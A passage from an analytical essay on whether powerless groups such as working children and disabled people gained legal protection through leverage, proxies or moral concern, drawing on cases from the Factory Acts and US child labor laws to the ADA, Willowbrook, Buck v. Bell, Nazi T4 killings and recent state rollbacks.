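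A more recent paper, *Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025), concludes that the sharp decline in child labor after 1833 did not happen. It takes the names of children from the records of two large cotton businesses, Quarry Bank Mill in Cheshire and the Strutt mills in Derbyshire, and looks them up in the 1851 census, which listed no job for about a third of them. Correcting for this raises the number of children aged eight to twelve in textile work in England and Wales to 58,000 if only cotton families under-reported, and to 72,000 if all textile families did. At the Strutt mills, children's share of the workforce rose from 17.9 percent in 1838 to 22 percent in 1841, then dropped to 11.5 percent in 1844.

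They show convincingly that the census missed many working children, but less convincingly that the inspectors were wrong. The census recorded textile jobs of every kind, probably including some in homes and small workshops, while the inspectors counted only factories. The Strutt figures begin in 1838, after the supposed drop. Large firms like Strutt could also afford the schools and double shifts that the law required for employing young children, and smaller firms may have stopped employing them.

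The number of working children is an incomplete measure of what the Acts did. The children whom You and Tertzakian traced would count as child workers in any census, but they attended school, the 1844 limit on hours had roughly halved their working day, and their employers bore some of the cost.

For the United States, Moehling (1999), in *State Child Labor Laws and the Decline of Child Labor*, separated the effect of laws from other trends more carefully. The share of children aged ten to fifteen with an occupation fell by more than 75 percent between 1880 and 1930. By 1900, according to the economic historian Robert Whaples, twenty-four states had a minimum age for factory work, typically about fourteen in the Northeast and upper Midwest, while most of the South had none. If these laws worked, employment should have fallen faster among thirteen-year-olds than among fourteen-year-olds in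 states that adopted a limit of fourteen, and the gap between the two ages should have widened more there than in states without one. Using samples from the censuses of 1880, 1900 and 1910, Moehling concluded that the laws explained little or none of the decline.

Doepke and Zilibotti object that this method can miss most of a law's effect. In their model, child labor starts to fall before the ban because the young couples who will later vote for it are already sending their children to school. Comparing the years just before and just after the ban would therefore show little change. But without the ban, the fall would have stopped early, and in their example the ban accounts for four fifths of the eventual decline. The objection is fair for long-run effects, though a model cannot show that American child labor would have stopped falling without a ban.

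Russo and Feigenbaum (2020), in *Regulating Child Labor*, used complete census records from 1880 to 1930 instead of samples and found large effects from both child labor laws and compulsory schooling. The laws had the largest effects in big cities, on the children of immigrants and on children whose parents worked in manufacturing, especially textiles. They had mixed effects on Black children and rural white children, whom reformers had not specifically targeted.

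Between 1910 and 1930, minimum-age laws were more than twice as effective for children born after their state began to require birth registration, presumably because employers and parents could no longer easily lie about a child's age. Lleras-Muney, in *Were Compulsory Attendance and Child Labor Laws Effective?*, found that among people who turned fourteen between 1915 and 1939, a law requiring one more year of school raised the amount of education they completed by about 5 percent.

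On balance, this evidence indicates that American laws kept many urban children out of work, although economic change would have kept some of them out anyway. The laws therefore imposed costs on employers and on the families that relied on children's wages.

### Mothers' votes

Women's suffrage gives a more direct test of what proxies can do. Grant Miller's *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (2008) compares American states that gave women the vote in different years. After women won the vote in a state, legislators changed how they voted almost at once, and local governments spent much more on public health, which paid for door-to-door hygiene campaigns. Child mortality fell by 8 to 15 percent, or about 20,000 fewer deaths a year nationwide. Only deaths from infectious diseases that better hygiene can prevent went down, so a general rise in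 living standards probably doesn't explain the decline.

The children had not changed, and mothers presumably loved them just as much before they could vote, but politicians now had to worry about losing women's votes. This is some of the best evidence that concern for the powerless achieves more when the people who feel it have leverage. It is also evidence that the concern existed before women could vote. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right that women won the vote mostly because attitudes changed, then the leverage that saved these children did not come from a threat.

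### Whether self-interest was enough

The parents in Doepke and Zilibotti's model care about how their own children will live as adults. Without that concern, they would never pay for school, and the majority for a ban would never form. The model omits only concern for other people's children. Doepke and Zilibotti acknowledge that this concern exists and may be found in any social group, but they set it aside to concentrate on economic interests. A weaver who wanted higher wages and also hated to see small children in the mill would have supported the law for both reasons, and we cannot learn from wage data which mattered more to him.

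The model has a harder time accounting for the leaders of the early campaigns. In it, a ban lowers the incomes of skilled workers and, at least at first, of employers. Percival was a doctor, Peel owned cotton mills and Ashley was an aristocrat, so none of them competed with children for unskilled work.

The content of the laws is also hard to explain by wages alone. Doepke and Zilibotti compare child labor laws to the rules that unions seek against foreign workers and other outsiders. A worker who only wants less competition has no reason to care whether the children he excludes from the mill end up in worse jobs in another trade. Yet the 1833 Act required schooling for the younger children who stayed in the mills. Some supporters no doubt saw schooling as a way to make children more expensive to hire, but people made other arguments for it too.

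Adults' self-interest still makes children a weaker counterexample to the strong leverage account. Humanitarian campaigners won narrow, badly enforced laws for decades before unions took up the cause, and nobody can be confident that broad bans would have passed if no adults had stood to gain. A defender of the strong account could therefore argue instead that a group needs either leverage or interests that match those of people who have it. This theory is more plausible, but it differs from the strong account because it doesn't require a group to have leverage of its own. Children never gained the power to make anyone worse off for neglecting them, and adults could have repealed all of these laws without children's consent.

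The revised theory also predicts that protection will not extend beyond the shared interest. The farm exemptions fit that prediction well, but the 1802 limits on apprentices' hours and the laws against cruelty at home do not, because hardly anyone with power stood to profit from them.

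## How disabled people gained legal rights

Disabled Americans gained public help in roughly the order that the leverage account predicts. In 1918 Congress paid to retrain wounded soldiers. In 1920 it extended vocational training to civilians with physical disabilities, many of them hurt at work, and by 1941 forty-five states had laws to compensate injured workers. People with mental illness or intellectual disability became eligible for the training program only during the Second World War, when employers were short of labor. In the 1950s Congress added benefits for disabled people of working age who could not hold a job, as Young (1997) recounts in *Equality of Opportunity*, a history published by the National Council on Disability.

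Wounded soldiers and injured workers gained protection before children with profound intellectual disability, who were the last to get it. A government that may need another army has good reason to look after its wounded, and any worker can imagine losing a hand in a machine. In 1927 the U.S. Supreme Court allowed states to sterilize people it considered "feeble-minded", and in 1970 many states still let schools turn away children with profound intellectual disability.

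This order is decent evidence for the weak leverage account, although sympathy may have followed the same order, since people admired wounded soldiers and often thought intellectual disability shameful. The account does not explain why the law later covered people who could neither fight nor work.

### A right that hardly anyone had asked for

Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 was the first federal civil rights law for disabled people. It bars any program that receives federal money from excluding an "otherwise qualified handicapped individual" solely because of the handicap. Senator Hubert Humphrey, whose granddaughter had Down syndrome, had proposed adding disability to the Civil Rights Act in 1972, but the proposal failed. It had no organized constituency, and supporters of the Civil Rights Act feared that reopening the law would give opponents a chance to weaken it.

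A few congressional staff members then put similar words into a job training bill, apparently because they worried that employers would refuse to hire the disabled people the government trained. Tani's *After 504* (2023) reports that the staff consulted few disabled people. Corada's *The Twin Pillars*, a reprinted chapter of Young's history, reports that no witness had suggested the provision and that no member of Congress mentioned it in the floor debate. President Nixon vetoed the bill twice because of its cost, but he never objected to the provision, Section 504, which included no funding. Disabled people protested against the vetoes, but many activists were only vaguely aware of Section 504 as late as 1975.

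The worry about wasted training is a case of third-party gain, since taxpayers had paid for the training. But Section 504 also covered schools, hospitals and libraries. The staff had copied its wording from laws against race and sex discrimination, and Black Americans had won the model for those laws through a decade of protest. The sociologist John Skrentny, in *The Minority Rights Revolution* (2002), argues that officials in this period extended civil rights to several groups largely because they saw them as similar to Black Americans. If so, one group's leverage produced a rule that spread to people who had applied hardly any pressure. This is like Sugden's suggestion that a rule of mutual aid can extend beyond the circumstances that produced it. The provision also seemed to require no spending, which helped it pass. Legislators who did not notice it made no sacrifice by voting for it,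 so its passage is weak evidence of how much they cared.

The cost became obvious when officials had to write the regulations, because about 16,000 school systems and 7,000 hospitals received federal money. By 1975, lawyers at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare had drafted strict rules on accessible buildings and the schooling of disabled children, but their superiors kept postponing them. Jim Cherry, a disabled lawyer, sued, and in July 1976 a court ordered the department to issue the regulations. The secretary, David Mathews, left office without signing them. His successor, Joseph Califano, worried about the expense and considered weaker requirements.

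By then disabled people had a national coalition that included blind people, deaf people and wheelchair users. On April 5, 1977, it held demonstrations in Washington and at the department's offices in nine other cities. In San Francisco, well over a hundred people stayed in the building for more than three weeks. Officials first tried to drive them out by stopping food deliveries and cutting off the telephones, although some protesters needed attendants, medication or catheters. Local grocers and the Black Panthers brought food, and Governor Jerry Brown intervened on the protesters' behalf. Califano signed the regulations unchanged on April 28.

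Corada's chapter concludes that he would have had to sign eventually, but that the protests made it very hard for him to weaken the rules first. That is plausible, given the court order. Congress had created the right without a mass movement, but disabled people had to organize before the government would impose the costs of that right on anyone.

The occupiers could do little material harm to the department, but they could embarrass Califano. "When you put the pressure on, you embarrass politicians," said Phyllis Rubenfeld, a later president of the coalition. The public would have blamed him for mistreating people in wheelchairs. He gave in to protect his reputation, but the protesters' power over him depended on public sympathy.

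The government then paid disability organizations to teach disabled people how to use the new rules. The organizations had trained about 25,000 people by 1982, according to one estimate. Tani found that among 500 trainees in the Midwest, 34 percent had a mobility impairment and only 3 percent had a mental impairment. People with intellectual disabilities mostly relied on a different movement, which their parents had started.

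### The parents' movement and the Pennsylvania case

In the 1930s and 1940s, parents of children with intellectual disabilities began to find one another through newspaper advertisements and meet in private homes. By 1950 they had 88 groups with 19,300 members, according to the Minnesota Governor's Council on Developmental Disabilities' *The Reawakening 1950–1980*. That year they formed a national association, which grew to about 107,000 members in 1967 and 221,000 in 1977. The parents told the professionals who ran the services that they spoke for their sons and daughters.

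This is the proxy route in its plainest form, but parental love doesn't explain the timing, since parents presumably loved their children in 1920 too. The Minnesota council attributes the timing to postwar prosperity, which gave families more education and free time. Shame was another obstacle, even in a family as powerful as the Kennedys. In 1941 Joseph Kennedy arranged a lobotomy for his daughter Rosemary, who had an intellectual disability. It left her severely disabled, and the family kept her out of public view for about two decades. In 1961 her brother John, by then president, appointed a panel to improve services for people like her.

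Some parents also had wider aims. An official of the national association gave as one reason for organizing that it was "not enough spiritually just to care for one's own child".

The Pennsylvania parents' association had spent 23 years trying to educate excluded children itself. In January 1971, it and the parents of thirteen children sued the state. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania explains in *Pennsylvania Ass'n, Ret'd Child. v. Commonwealth of Pa* (1972) that state law allowed schools to refuse any child whom a psychologist certified as "uneducable and untrainable", and to postpone admission indefinitely for a child with a mental age below five. The parents' lawyer, Gilhool, estimated in *The Uses of Litigation* that 50,000 of the state's children with intellectual disabilities were in school and 20,000 to 25,000 were not.

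He argued from *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against racial segregation, that if a state educates some children, it must educate all of them on equal terms. He also relied on a 1938 Supreme Court footnote, which suggested that judges should look especially closely at laws affecting "discrete and insular minorities" because prejudice can prevent such groups from defending themselves through ordinary politics. Under this doctrine, a group's lack of political power is a reason to give it legal protection.

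The factual argument was that every child could benefit from education. Gilhool argued that, with schooling, 25 out of every 30 people with intellectual disabilities could support themselves in ordinary jobs, four more could do so in sheltered jobs, and the remaining one could learn to take care of himself to a significant degree. The state asked to settle after hearing four of the eight expert witnesses. It agreed to give every child with an intellectual disability a free education suited to the child's capacities by September 1972, though it did not concede that its laws were unconstitutional.

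The children's future power and the benefit to third parties can explain why a state would school the 29 who might support themselves, but not why it would school the thirtieth. The association could have left out the most severely disabled children, but it insisted on a rule with no exceptions.

Parents of less disabled children had a selfish reason to support such a rule. Gilhool cites research in the Philadelphia area finding that at least 26 percent of the children in classes for "educable" pupils with intellectual disabilities did not belong there. If psychologists made so many mistakes, any rule that allowed exclusion threatened children it was not meant for, much as it threatened the able workers in the ten-worker example. But psychologists were less likely to misjudge children as disabled as Timothy W., so these parents could have accepted a narrow exception for such children. Gilhool's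 legal argument, that the state owed all children the same, better explains why the most disabled children were included.

The settlement became a model for the Education for All Handicapped Children Act of 1975, but it also left districts a way to exclude some children. If children have a right to school because all of them can benefit, a district can argue that a particular child cannot. The Rochester school district later made this argument about Timothy, and Bownes rejected it in his 1989 ruling.

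In 1977 the association asked the court to hold Pennsylvania officials in contempt for failing to carry out the state's promises, and the parties did not settle that dispute until 1982, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *PARC v. Commonwealth of Pennsylvania*. A family without an organization behind it could hardly have kept up a lawsuit for eleven years.

### Willowbrook and the closing of the institutions

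Willowbrook was a state institution on Staten Island for people with intellectual disabilities. New York built it for about 4,000 residents, but by the mid-1960s it held about 6,000. Senator Robert Kennedy, Rosemary's brother, visited in 1965 and compared it to a snake pit, but conditions changed little. Jane Kurtin and Eric Aerts of the *Staten Island Advance* then reported on it, and in 1972 the television reporter Geraldo Rivera showed film of children lying in their own waste. Parents and civil liberties lawyers sued that March.

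In 1973 a federal judge refused to close Willowbrook but ordered the state to protect its residents from physical harm. He reasoned that people confined behind locked gates deserved conditions at least as good as prisoners had. In 1975 New York agreed to improve staffing, treatment and living conditions. In 1982 a court found that the state had broken the agreement, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Nysarc & Parisi v. Carey*. The last residents left in September 1987.

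Sympathy evidently mattered, because the film revealed nothing new about the residents' bargaining power. But Kennedy's visit had also attracted attention, which faded. The lawsuit kept the state under pressure after the coverage ended. In 2003, more than thirty years after Rivera's film, the state settled a dispute over where one former resident should live. It agreed to create a home for him under specified conditions.

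American law helps explain how such a case could last. When plaintiffs win a civil rights case, the court can make the government pay their lawyers. In 2019 a judge awarded about $2.8 million for the New York Civil Liberties Union's work on this one. The residents could never have paid these lawyers themselves, but Congress had in effect made it affordable to act on behalf of people with no money.

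In the United States, the number of people with intellectual and developmental disabilities in large state institutions fell from a peak of 194,650 in the late 1960s to 15,281 in 2021 (State of the States in Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities, *Number of People in Institutions in the United States*, 2024). The share of adults with these disabilities who lived in such institutions fell from 29.1 percent in 1967 to 0.7 percent in 2021 (Residential Information Systems Project, *Institutionalized Adults with IDD, 1967 to 2021*, 2025).

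States also saved money by closing institutions. The Residential Information Systems Project finds that community care costs much less per person, and since 1981 the federal government has shared the cost of that care through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Taxpayers' interests therefore explain part of the decline. Some parents opposed closures because they feared their children would be less safe elsewhere, so parents acting as proxies for their children did not all push for the same outcome.

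Taxpayers would have saved even more by closing the institutions and providing nothing. Instead, in 2020 Medicaid's home and community programs served 954,314 people with intellectual and developmental disabilities at an average cost of $49,787 each, about $47.5 billion in all. Few of these people will repay that in taxes. In some states, people still wait years for services, and the Residential Information Systems Project warned in February 2026 that Medicaid cuts would force more people to choose between an institution and no services at all.

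### The Americans with Disabilities Act

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 extended the ban on discrimination to private employers, shops, hotels and bus companies, and required them to make reasonable changes for disabled people. The National Council on the Handicapped, a federal agency later renamed the National Council on Disability, wrote the first draft. Congress had asked the agency in 1984 how to make disabled people more independent and less reliant on government programs.

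The Senate passed the bill by 76 to 8 on September 7, 1989. The most dramatic protests came after that vote. In late September, activists from ADAPT, a group that campaigned for accessible buses, occupied a federal building in Atlanta and then blockaded the Greyhound terminal. During the blockade, four buses left with about 80 passengers, instead of the usual twenty buses with 600. In March 1990, protesters left their wheelchairs and climbed the steps of the Capitol, and the next day police arrested 104 people inside. These details come from Corada's *Lobbying & Grass Roots Activities*, another chapter of Young's history. The House passed its version by 403 to 20 in May.

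The Greyhound blockade was ordinary leverage because it cost a company money. It cannot explain the Senate vote, but by then disabled people had spent more than a year lobbying and testifying for the bill. Protests and letters probably mattered more in the House, where business groups were pressing for dozens of changes. The protests and letters helped defeat several amendments that would have weakened the bill, though businesses got many of the changes they wanted. A lobbyist for small businesses complained that the Senate had treated the bill "as motherhood and apple pie". Politicians evidently thought that opposing it would look bad, which is another example of the reputation motive.

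Several of the bill's leaders had personal reasons to care. Senator Lowell Weicker had a son with Down syndrome, Senator Tom Harkin had a deaf brother, Representative Tony Coelho had epilepsy, and Senator Robert Dole had lost the use of his right arm in the Second World War. These ties help explain who sponsored the bill, but not why more than 400 representatives voted for it, since Humphrey's tie to his granddaughter had not been enough to pass his bill in 1972.

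Disabled veterans also helped indirectly. In 1947 President Truman set up a committee to find them jobs, and it later included people with intellectual disabilities and mental illness. Activists from different groups met at its annual conferences, where they founded the coalition behind the 1977 protests. A committee created for veterans, who had strong claims on the government, thus gave other disabled people a place to organize.

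Unlike parental love, the insurance motive had grown stronger over time. Young notes that American life expectancy rose from 47 years in 1900 to 74 in 1980, and that by then at least thirty million Americans were disabled. More voters could expect to become disabled themselves. This motive should favor people whose conditions can begin in adulthood, and cash benefits partly fit that prediction. Social Security pays disabled workers according to their past earnings, whereas people disabled from birth must draw on a parent's record or rely on a means-tested program that usually pays less. The Medicaid programs for people with intellectual disabilities do not fit the prediction, because they spend large sums on conditions that adults can no longer develop.

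Supporters of the bill also promised savings. Representative Steve Bartlett said that independence would spare taxpayers "substantial sums", and Representative Steny Hoyer argued that the country needed every willing worker to compete abroad. In *Consequences of Employment Protection?* (2001), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Angrist found that employment fell among disabled men and younger disabled women after the Act took effect. Other economists dispute that the Act was the cause. Despite this disappointing record, Congress broadened the Act's definition of disability by a large majority in 2008, which suggests that it did not support the Act only for the savings.

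A dispute over AIDS tested the coalition. The House added an amendment that would have let employers remove people with contagious diseases from jobs handling food, even without evidence that food could spread the disease. Disability groups refused to support the bill with the amendment, although most of their members had nothing to gain from refusing and could have lost the whole Act. Similarly, the able workers in the mutual aid game would have gained by dropping the members who needed the most help. The groups may have acted out of self-interest, fearing that Congress would exclude another disability next. The Senate eventually found a compromise.

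### The objection to calling disabled people powerless

Many disabled activists reject the idea that they were powerless and that others rescued them. After the Senate vote, Harkin told them, "This is your bill, and you earned it." Activists also point out that much of their weakness came from stairs, separate schools and institutions. Corada's *Growth of the Disability Rights Movement* adds that segregation isolated disabled people from one another as well as from everyone else, and that groups with different disabilities competed for the same public money. The belief that disabled people were helpless also did harm, because officials, charities and relatives used it to justify making decisions for them. In 1974, people with intellectual disabilities in Oregon founded their own organization, People First, after years of parents and professionals speaking for them.

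The objection correctly describes the people who occupied the San Francisco office, and their success is no evidence against the strong leverage account. It is also right about many people with milder intellectual disabilities. It does not apply to Timothy, who depended completely on other people and could not have joined People First.

American judges and lawmakers have disagreed about whether disabled people lack political power. In *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985), the Supreme Court struck down a Texas city's demand for a special permit for a group home for people with intellectual disabilities. But it refused to give them the extra constitutional protection that some minorities receive, partly because Congress and the states had passed laws to help them, which the Court took as evidence that they were not politically powerless. Five years later, Congress declared in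 the Americans with Disabilities Act that disabled people had been "relegated to a position of political powerlessness". Congress removed that finding in 2008.

The Court's inference was weak because a law that helps a group does not by itself prove that the group has power. The law may be the work of its members' parents, their lawyers or strangers. If every protected group counted as powerful because it had protection, the strong leverage account would be true by definition and would explain nothing.

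### The UN convention and guardianship

Disabled people had much more influence over the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the United Nations adopted in 2006. Their organizations took part in the negotiations under the slogan "Nothing about us without us", and held twelve of the forty seats in the group that wrote the working draft. The treaty requires governments to consult disabled people on laws that affect them. More than 180 countries have ratified it. The United States has not, because the Senate fell five votes short of a two-thirds majority in 2012. Opponents had warned that the treaty would threaten parents' right to homeschool their children.

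The activists' organizing explains much of the treaty's content, and concern for reputation probably explains many of the ratifications, as with the children's convention. Neither explains why the treaty covers people who could not take part in the negotiations. The drafters wrote it for all disabled people, including those who need the most intensive support.

The most disputed part of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities is Article 12, which says that disabled people have "legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life". Legal capacity is the power to make decisions that the law recognizes, such as signing a lease, refusing an operation or getting married. Many countries remove some or all of this power through guardianship. A court finds that an adult cannot manage their own affairs and appoints someone else to decide for them. Guardians are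 supposed to protect the person, and some do it well. But guardianship can take away whatever bargaining power the person had, because they may lose control of their money, medical care and home, and in some places the right to vote or go to court.

Rusi Stanev, a Bulgarian man diagnosed with schizophrenia, lost most of his legal capacity in 2000. A local official became his guardian and placed him in a remote institution without consulting him. Bulgarian law did not let Stanev himself ask a court to restore his capacity. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2012 that Bulgaria had detained him unlawfully and kept him in degrading conditions.

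Loving relatives can also overrule a disabled person's wishes. Jenny Hatch, a Virginia woman with Down syndrome, worked in a thrift shop and wanted to live with her employers, who were also her friends. Her mother and stepfather sought guardianship over her and wanted her to stay in a group home, where they may sincerely have thought she would be safer. In 2013, when she was 29, a judge let her live with her friends. They became her guardians for one year, after which they were to help her make her own decisions.

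Proxies can disagree with each other too. In 2000 the father of a former Willowbrook resident wanted to move his son from New York to Puerto Rico. Lawyers for the former residents got a temporary court order to stop the move, and the parties later agreed on visits.

In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention interpreted Article 12 to mean that governments must abolish guardianship and all other systems in which one person decides for another. The committee wants to replace them with supported decision-making, in which helpers explain the options and communicate the person's choice but do not override it. If the helpers cannot find out what the person wants after a serious effort, they must follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences" rather than their own view of the person's best interests. Peru abolished guardianship for most disabled adults in 2018, and Colombia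 followed in 2019.

Several governments, including Canada's and Australia's, had already declared that they read the treaty as allowing substitute decisions in some circumstances. Melvyn Freeman and colleagues (2015), in *Reversing Hard Won Victories in the Name of Human Rights*, argue that the committee's interpretation could harm the people it is meant to protect. Someone in an acute psychosis may refuse treatment that they would want once they recovered, and without it they may lose their health, freedom or life. Supporters of the committee reply that doctors and relatives have long used such emergencies to justify controlling people who could have made their own decisions with help.

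Both sides have a good point, but they are often thinking of different people. Hatch could say where she wanted to live, so there was little excuse for ignoring her. The present wishes of a person in a temporary crisis may conflict with their past and future ones. Timothy could not have told anyone where he wanted to live, so a supporter would have had to guess from what seemed to calm or distress him, much as a conscientious guardian would have. The committee's rule would matter when that guess conflicted with the helper's own idea of what was good for him, but Timothy could not have complained if the helper had ignored the rule.

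## Cases in which protection failed or was withdrawn

Timothy W., the mill apprentices and the residents of Willowbrook all eventually gained some protection. Cases like theirs count against the strong leverage account, but they can't be used to test the weak one. Suppose 60 of 100 groups with leverage win protection, and 10 of 100 groups without it do. A historian who studied only the 70 successes would find ten groups that won protection without leverage and might conclude that leverage hardly matters, even though groups with leverage were six times as likely to win protection.

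If leverage matters, protection should fail more often for people who have none. It should also lapse when their proxies lose power or when third parties stop gaining from it. If moral concern matters more, protection should fail after changes in what people believe about a group, regardless of the group's power. These predictions are hard to separate in practice, because anyone who wants to exploit or abandon a group has a motive to think badly of it.

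### Carrie Buck and forced sterilization

In the early twentieth century, many educated Americans believed that poverty, crime and promiscuity came from inherited mental defects. Virginia passed a law in 1924 that let state institutions sterilize inmates. Albert Priddy, who ran one of these institutions, wanted the courts to approve the law before he used it widely. He chose Carrie Buck, who was eighteen, as his test case. Her foster parents had asked a court to commit her after she became pregnant. She said their nephew had raped her.

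Buck had two nominal proxies, a guardian and a lawyer. The guardian appealed against the sterilization because Priddy wanted a test case, and the lawyer was a former board member of the institution who favored sterilization. The lawyer called no witnesses and conceded that she was feeble-minded, according to Encyclopedia Virginia's *Buck v. Bell (1927)*. The historian Paul Lombardo wrote that an onlooker might have counted "two lawyers working for Dr. Priddy and none for Carrie Buck". The Supreme Court ruled against her by eight to one, and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that sterilization could "prevent our being swamped with incompetence". Historians have since found evidence that neither Buck nor her daughter had any mental illness, and the daughter made her school's honor roll.

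A proxy who was really on her side might have helped her. In 1917 George Mallory had sued the same institution for sterilizing his wife. He lost his claim for damages, but the state's highest court freed the relatives whom the institution still held, and the case made superintendents more cautious. Virginia's legislature responded in 1920 by paying superintendents' legal costs in such cases and declaring all existing commitments lawful. The later federal rule that paid the Willowbrook residents' lawyers instead made it easier for residents to sue.

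States sterilized 8,515 people between 1907 and 1927. In the decade after the Supreme Court's ruling in *Buck v. Bell*, they sterilized almost 28,000, more than six times as many per year. The total reached almost 70,000, including about 20,000 in California, according to Teaching American History's *Buck v. Bell*. North Carolina did not end its program until 1977. The Supreme Court has never overturned the decision. Virginia repealed its law in 1974, and a later settlement required the state to try to find the people it had sterilized and tell them what had happened.

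Buck's powerlessness made her an easy target, as the leverage account predicts, but her ability to contribute did not protect her. Priddy testified that she could leave, work and marry after the operation, so he evidently thought her employable. A false theory of heredity mattered more to the outcome, but beliefs alone don't explain it. The eugenics movement began in England, which never passed a sterilization law. English inmates had no more leverage than Buck, but Catholics and many in the labor movement, who had votes, opposed sterilization there.

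### The Nazi killings and the bishop's protest

In October 1939 German health officials began urging parents to send disabled children to special clinics, where staff killed them with drug overdoses or by starvation. At least 10,000 children died. From January 1940 a second program, code-named T4, moved adults from institutions to six gassing sites. T4 officials counted 70,273 people killed at these sites by August 1941, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Nazi "Euthanasia" Program*.

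T4's doctors used questionnaires that stressed each patient's capacity for work to choose their victims. According to T4-Denkmal's *Exclusion of adults*, patients who could work productively and independently were the most likely to survive. Those who could only weave mats or glue bags were in much greater danger, as were bedridden patients and those staff found disruptive. Whether a patient's condition was hereditary made no difference in practice, although the regime claimed to be protecting the race from hereditary defects.

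The same doctors, judging people in the same kinds of institution at the same time, tended to spare those whose labor was useful, which is strong evidence for the weak leverage account. But these patients gained only survival from being useful, and they remained under the control of people who might kill them once they could no longer work.

The organizers also invented causes of death and sent families urns of ashes from a common pile. They would have had little reason to do so if they had thought nobody cared about the victims.

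In July 1941, Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, protested to the provincial authorities. He then reported the planned removal of patients to the police and the state prosecutor as murder, which was still a capital crime. Nobody acted, and on August 3 he told his congregation about the killings. He appealed to divine law and the criminal code, but also to his listeners' self-interest. If the state could kill unproductive people, he said, "woe betide us all when we become old and frail!" Thousands of copies of the sermon circulated, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *German Bishop Condemns The Killing Of People With Disabilities*.

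German History in Documents and Images' *Excerpt from Bishop von Galen's Sermon* includes the regime's internal discussion of how to respond to Galen. One propaganda official proposed hanging him. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, feared that any action against the bishop would lose the regime the support of Münster, and perhaps of all Westphalia, for the rest of the war. Another official warned that an arrest would make Galen a martyr, and that families with men at the front might believe his claim that wounded soldiers would be next. The regime left him alone but persecuted some lower-ranking priests who read his sermon aloud. On August 24 Hitler ordered T4 to stop.

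These memoranda are unusually direct evidence of leverage because they record the reasons powerful people gave in private for sparing an opponent. They explain Galen's survival better than they explain Hitler's order to halt T4. T4's planners had estimated in 1939 that they would kill about 70,000 people, and they had reached that number by the time of the order, which may have made stopping easier.

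The killing of children never stopped. In August 1942 doctors and nurses resumed killing adults, this time with drugs, injections and starvation. They did this in many hospitals, which made the killing harder for outsiders to notice. Historians estimate that the whole program killed 250,000 people. The later victims included elderly patients and people from bombed cities, so Galen's warning to his congregation proved accurate.

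Galen could restrain the regime only as far as his followers could see what it was doing. The regime needed calm in Westphalia, which it could get either by sparing the patients or by killing them more discreetly. Proxies also choose whom to speak for. By the autumn of 1941, SS and police units had murdered some 30,000 patients in occupied Poland and neighboring regions to make room for German settlers. Nobody with comparable influence in Germany spoke up for them, and in September Galen wrote a letter endorsing the war against "Judeo-Bolshevism".

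### Early deaths in England

Today's failures are more often neglect than deliberate harm. England's health service reviews the deaths of people with learning disabilities, the British term for intellectual disabilities. Yu, Ditzel and colleagues report in *Learning from Lives and Deaths* that adults with learning disabilities who died in 2024 had a median age of 62.8, compared with 81.8 for all adults. Neglect explains only part of this 19-year gap, because some causes of intellectual disability, such as Down syndrome, also damage the heart or other organs.

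Reviewers classed 39.0 percent of deaths among people with a learning disability as avoidable, against 21.1 percent in the general population. A health minister told Parliament that people with learning disabilities are "almost twice as likely to die from an avoidable cause" (Parallel Parliament, *People with a Learning Disability and Autistic People*, 2026). The comparison is misleading because only deaths before the age of 75 can count as avoidable, and most people without a learning disability die later. Among people who died between 50 and 64, the avoidable share was 47.8 percent for those with a learning disability and 71.7 percent for the general population.

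Timely and effective treatment might have prevented about a quarter of the deaths, 23.3 percent in 2021 and 25.0 percent in 2024. The overall share of deaths that were avoidable fell from 46.3 to 39.0 percent over the same period, but the entire fall was in deaths that public health measures could have prevented, probably largely because fewer people were dying of COVID-19. Reviewers also found that doctors had decided against attempting resuscitation for 77.4 percent of those who died in 2024. Staff had correctly completed and followed these decisions in only about two thirds of cases.

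The law gives these patients the same right to free health care as everyone else. But a patient who can't describe a pain or complain about a missed diagnosis needs someone at the bedside to do it for them. This fits the proxy explanation, though the figures can't test it. Adults who lived in a family home had a median age at death of 39.7, compared with 62.1 for those in nursing homes, presumably because younger people are more likely to live with their parents. The failures also aren't limited to the least powerful. A group of people with learning disabilities who help to produce the review write that people with mild disabilities, like themselves, need more help to avoid deaths from causes such as heart attacks.

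The group also asks officials not to stop looking, "because that puts us back in the dark". The 2024 review was the last that the King's College London team was commissioned to write. NHS England says in *Health and Care of People with Learning Disabilities* that a separate set of annual statistics will not appear in December 2026 because of "resource constraints", and that a replacement should follow in summer 2027. Relatives and charities can hardly press for better care if they don't know where it is failing.

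### Child labor rules and disability support since 2021

Nineteen American states have loosened their child labor rules since 2021, five of them in 2026, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Child labor*, a tracker from a think tank with ties to labor unions. Nineteen have strengthened their rules, and several have done both. Restaurant, hotel, grocery and homebuilding associations supported many of the bills to loosen them, and some lawmakers said they wanted to relieve a labor shortage. Most of the changes let teenagers work longer hours, serve alcohol or start work without a permit. Some went further, including a 2026 change in West Virginia that deleted the state's list of jobs too dangerous for minors and left those whom federal law doesn't cover without that protection.

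Governors and advocacy groups stopped or softened some of these bills.

| State | Proposed change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | Longer hours; no permits for workers under 16 | The governor vetoed both |
| Ohio | Later hours at ages 14 and 15 | The governor vetoed a 2025 bill; a new bill allowing some later hours became law in 2026 |
| Virginia | Hazardous work for 16-year-old apprentices | Education advocates got the exemption removed before the bill passed in 2026 |
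| Michigan | No work permits | The state had strengthened permits in 2024; the House voted to abolish them in 2026 |
| Arkansas | No age checks or parental permission | Law since 2023; a 2025 bill to restore permits failed |
| Iowa | Longer hours, more hazardous work, no permits | Law since 2023; a 2024 bill to restore permits failed |

Opponents were more successful at blocking changes than at reversing them. Arkansas also took a power away from parents, children's most obvious proxies, and gave employers easier access to workers. All this fits the idea that protection weakens when influential people stop gaining from it. But the federal minimums set in 1938 remain in force, and teenagers lost far less than children had gained since 1833.

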